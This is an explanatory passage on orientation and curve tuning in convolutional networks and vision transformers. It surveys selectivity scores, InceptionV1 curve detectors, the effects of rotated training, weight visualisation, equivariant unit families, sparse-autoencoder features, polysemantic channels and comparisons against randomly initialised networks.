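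The third unit counts as unselective on both scores, although it responds strongly at two angles and not at all at the two between them. The curve is therefore worth checking as well as the score. Curves with several peaks are common in some tests. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) found that units in convolutional networks typically had more than one peak as an object turned about a vertical axis, whereas neurons in a monkey's higher visual cortex usually had one.

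Responses can be negative before rectification, which causes another problem. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the smallest response from the whole curve before computing 1 minus the circular variance. This raises the score of the first unit in the table from 0.3 to 0.5. But a unit with responses of 102, 101, 100 and 101 also scores 0.5 after the subtraction, although its response hardly depends on the angle.

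Mohan and colleagues test each unit's score against chance by shuffling the orientation labels. They measure every unit at five stripe spacings and keep the best score, and they do the same for the shuffled data so that the selection doesn't inflate the result. The test doesn't exclude units with very shallow tuning, because a smooth curve that varies by 1 percent can still be far more orderly than its shuffled versions.

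Vision transformers divide an image into patches and can combine information from all of them at every layer. Many of their units are orientation selective even though the layers don't slide small kernels over their input. *Mean-Field Analysis of Orientation Selectivity in Inhibition-Dominated Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) describes a model of randomly connected spiking neurons that also produced strongly selective cells, although each cell received input from many neurons with different preferred orientations. So a unit's selectivity isn't evidence that its incoming weights share an axis.

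### Curves in InceptionV1

The most thorough measurements of tuning in a convolutional network are of ten curve detectors in one layer of InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that strongly activated one of these units and recorded the responses of the whole group. Each unit's tuning curve had a single bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped responding, another began. An arc that opens upwards differs from one that opens downwards, so the orientation of a curve spans the full 360 degrees, and a selectivity score for these units shouldn't double the angles.

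Drawn curves gave similar results, raising the units' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. However, tiny changes in a drawing's angle or curvature sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations, so the smooth bump is only an approximation.

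For one of the units, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated it. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 percent of the unit's average output. The paper attributes much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, since many photographs labelled as having no curve turned out to contain a faint one.

The results also qualify an argument in Frija-Altarac's thesis, which cites curve detectors' weak second response at 180 degrees as support for bipolar filters. This second response appears in two earlier layers but not in the ten units studied most closely, so it can disappear within a few layers.

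### Rotating the training images

In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, Henderson and Serences (2021) tested whether the training images determine which orientations units prefer. They trained 12 copies of VGG-16 on ImageNet, four with the images upright, four with them rotated by 22.5 degrees and four with them rotated by 45 degrees. A round mask hid the images' straight borders, which would otherwise have rotated too.

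Vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in upright photographs. In the networks trained on these photographs, more units preferred vertical or horizontal than any other orientation, and those units also had the narrowest tuning. Both preferences shifted by 22.5 or 45 degrees in the networks trained on rotated images. The square pixel grid can't explain this, because it was the same for all 12 networks. *Weight Banding* found a similar effect in the weights of other networks trained on images rotated by 90 degrees.

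Henderson and Serences also measured how well each layer could distinguish nearby angles. If $f_i(\theta)$ is the average response of unit $i$ and $v_i(\theta)$ is the variance of its response across images with the same orientation, the Fisher information is

$$\mathrm{FI}(\theta)=\sum_i\frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{v_i(\theta)}$$

A unit helps most in distinguishing angles on the slopes of its tuning curve, where a small rotation changes its response, and not at all at the peak. This explains why deep layers were best at distinguishing angles about 5 degrees to either side of vertical and horizontal, and worse at exactly vertical and horizontal, the angles the units preferred. Untrained copies were almost equally sensitive at all angles. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* reports that three other networks trained on ImageNet had patterns of orientation sensitivity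 similar to humans'.

The change with depth is less certain. In the main test, which used photographs filtered to contain a narrow range of orientations, the first four to six layers had little or no bias, and the bias grew in later layers. When Henderson and Serences used fine stripes instead, many first-layer units already preferred vertical or horizontal, and the proportion hardly changed in later layers. The filtered photographs contained mostly coarse patterns, and early units may respond poorly to these because their receptive fields are small.

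These results also illustrate how a unit's preferences can differ from what its weights suggest. Frija-Altarac found that the strongest deep filters in VGG16 have vertical gradients. If those gradients alone determined the units' preferences, most deep units should detect horizontal edges, but Henderson and Serences found peaks at both vertical and horizontal orientations. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different trained copies of the network and Frija-Altarac examined only the strongest filters.

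### Different views of one filter

Frija-Altarac's three-axis plot of gradient and DC components can display hundreds of kernels at once. It shows whether the kernels share an axis and whether they mainly blur or detect gradients, but not which channel each kernel belongs to. If the fine-texture and smooth-area channels of a high-low frequency detector exchanged kernels, the unit would respond most strongly to the opposite border, but the plot would not change.

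*Visualizing Weights* recommends a different summary, based on non-negative matrix factorisation. The ordinary form of this technique approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Kernels also contain negative weights, so the one-sided version restricts only one of the two tables. Applied to a filter with three factors, it can be written as

$$W_{o,c}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{3}h_{c,k}\,P_k\qquad h_{c,k}\ge 0$$

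where $P_k$ is a small grid and $h_{c,k}$ is the amount of it in the kernel for channel $c$. Displaying the three grids as red, green and blue turns a filter with any number of channels into one small colour picture.

In this form, a channel with kernel $E$ and one with kernel $-E$ can't use the same grid, because the amounts can't be negative. A bipolar filter therefore needs at least two factors, and its opposed channels appear as different colours. Principal component analysis would represent both channels with one pattern, using scores of opposite sign. That description is more useful for seeing the common axis, while separate factors are more useful for seeing the two groups of channels.

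Factorising several filters together can reveal more. *Visualizing Weights* reduced the weights of six high-low frequency detectors largely to two factors. One factor consists of channels for fine texture, and the other of channels for smooth areas. The six filters differ mainly in the arrangement of these factors.

The method hides variation within each group and any structure that doesn't fit into the chosen number of factors. A factor can also combine channels with different meanings. For example, some units in InceptionV1 detect boundaries by responding to transitions both from fine to smooth and from smooth to fine. A basic factorisation puts the detectors of both transitions into one factor. Rectification is another difficulty because the network applies it to individual channels, not to the factors.

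| View | What is visible | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of DC and gradient components | Axis, strength and sign of every kernel | Which channel each kernel reads; finer patterns |
| Matrix factorisation | Spatial layout of a few groups of channels | Differences within a group |
| Separate kernels beside pictures of what their channels detect | Individual connections and their meaning | The many small weights left out for lack of space |
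| Expanded weights | Combined effect of several layers | Effects that depend on rectification |

Expanded weights are the product of the weights of successive layers, ignoring the rectification between them. They can reveal a simple pattern behind many connections. In one InceptionV1 unit, they showed that many inputs combined to detect the absence of colour in the centre.

Expanded weights fail for the boundary detectors. Suppose one channel carries $\mathrm{ReLU}(e)$, another carries $\mathrm{ReLU}(-e)$, and a unit adds them. The unit computes $|e|$, but the expanded weights leave out the rectification and give $e+(-e)=0$, as if the earlier signal had no effect.

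### Families of rotated units

Many units in InceptionV1 are approximate copies of one another at different angles. Olah and colleagues call this naturally occurring equivariance, because rotating the image moves each unit's response, nearly unchanged, to the next unit in the family. Curve detectors repeat only after 360 degrees, edge and line detectors after 180, and some hatched-texture detectors after 90.

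In other families, the units differ in size or colour. A colour-contrast unit responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so swapping its two hues has the same effect as rotating it by 180 degrees. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dogs' heads facing left and right, become more prominent.

The connections between two families also follow a pattern. If a rotation $T$ turns channel $c$ into channel $T(c)$ and filter $o$ into filter $T(o)$, then approximately

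$$W_{T(o),\,T(c)}=T(W_{o,c})$$

This shortens the description of a network. 100 kernels connect two families of ten evenly spaced units each, but if the rule held exactly, ten kernels would be enough, one for each possible difference in angle, and rotation would produce the rest. A family can also feed units that have no preferred orientation. For example, InceptionV1 combines green-purple contrast detectors at many angles into a detector for a green centre with a purple surround.

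Complete families of rotated filters would also give a layer a low shuffled baseline, because their axes cover all orientations evenly. Rotated copies are scarce deeper in the network, which fits the thesis's finding that deep filters tend to share a vertical axis, although the two observations come from different networks.

Olah and colleagues tested their interpretation by training a network in which half of the units had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. The network developed counterparts to several InceptionV1 families, including curve and boundary detectors. Its accuracy was very poor, since they made no effort to tune it, so the experiment supports the existence of the families but doesn't show that a good classifier could rely on them. Families that form without this constraint are inexact. Researchers have to find them by inspection, and a unit may have a few connections that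 its supposed copies lack.

*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* later measured equivariance across whole layers. In a trained AlexNet, equivariance to left-right mirroring increased through the convolutional layers. It was weaker for up-down mirroring and weaker still for 90-degree rotation, which is consistent with the mirrored pairs in InceptionV1's middle layers. But the first layer was more equivariant to mirroring in an untrained AlexNet than in the trained one, probably because random filters have no strong orientation. High equivariance therefore doesn't prove that a layer contains families of oriented detectors.

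### When features and channels don't match

The ten curve detectors leave gaps between some of their preferred orientations. Part of the explanation is that other units, called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two very different angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton filled these gaps with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the vector $x$ of all the channel values at one position as

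$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed combination of channels, called a feature, and training keeps most of the amounts $f_i(x)$ at zero. In the branch that contains the curve detectors, Gorton used eight times as many features as channels. Besides those in the gaps, some features closely matched known curve detectors.

The autoencoder also split one double curve detector into three main features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both curves was an error of the method. When she trained more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, that feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, as one would expect if the unit combined two separate signals. Gorton describes the work as a very early report that relies on examples, so it doesn't establish how common such splits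 are.

A feature of this kind has no filter of its own, because the network rectifies each channel before the autoencoder combines them. Its selectivity is easy to measure with drawn curves, but it has no single set of kernels from which to compute coherence.

Some channels detect unrelated features. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of channel 1660 near the end of ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To find such channels, they calculated how much each channel in the preceding layer contributed to a channel's response for images of each class. They counted the channel as mixed if the contributions for two classes had a cosine similarity below 0.5; for clocks and cauliflowers, it was 0.47.

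They then split each mixed channel without changing the network's output. Let $a$ be the contribution from inputs that matter mainly for the first class, $b$ from those that matter mainly for the second, and $s$ from all the others. One new channel receives $a+s$, another $b+s$ and a third $s$, which the network subtracts to avoid counting it twice:

$$(a+s)+(b+s)-s=a+b+s$$

On new images of the first class, the first channel had on average 114 percent of the original activation and the second had −21 percent. For the second class, the averages were −9 and 125 percent. The third channel stayed close to zero. The method therefore separated the two signals well, but it requires class labels and finds only mixtures in which the two classes use different inputs.

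Mixed channels could complicate the measurement of a common axis. If half of a filter's kernels served one feature and lay along the horizontal, while the other half served another and lay along the vertical, the coherence of the whole filter would be about zero. Splitting the inputs as Hesse and colleagues do and scoring each group separately would reveal both axes. Their own example, channel 1660 of ResNet50, can't be used for this. The network's 3 by 3 layers have at most 512 channels, so the kernels that feed channel 1660 are 1 by 1 and have signs but no gradients.

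### What random networks score

Convincing descriptions of units or features are weak evidence of learning if an untrained network yields equally convincing ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, matching the mean and variance of each weight matrix.

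For each autoencoder, a separate language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from passages of text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. Features from trained and random versions of the larger Pythia models had similar scores, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input for every word with fresh noise, scores fell almost to chance, so the test detected some structure. Random weights had preserved much of that structure, so it evidently came from the text.

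A more specific measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words or word fragments. This spread increased in the trained models' later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. Features in the random models mostly remained tied to one or a few words.

Orientation selectivity needs the same control, because a random kernel can be selective too. If the stripes are wide, a pure gradient kernel such as $E$ responds in proportion to $|\cos\delta|$, where $\delta$ is the angle between its gradient and the direction across the stripes. Over all angles, this response has a circular variance of 2/3, regardless of the gradient's direction. Mohan and colleagues found that training made orientation-selective units more common in the early and middle layers of one vision transformer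 but less common in its deep layers. Without the untrained network for comparison, the selective units remaining in the deep layers might have seemed learned.

Gorton's curve features lack such a comparison. Their tuning to drawn curves is much more specific evidence than a score for how well a description fits, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. This could be checked by training the same autoencoder on an InceptionV1 with random weights and counting how many of its features respond to curves at only one orientation.
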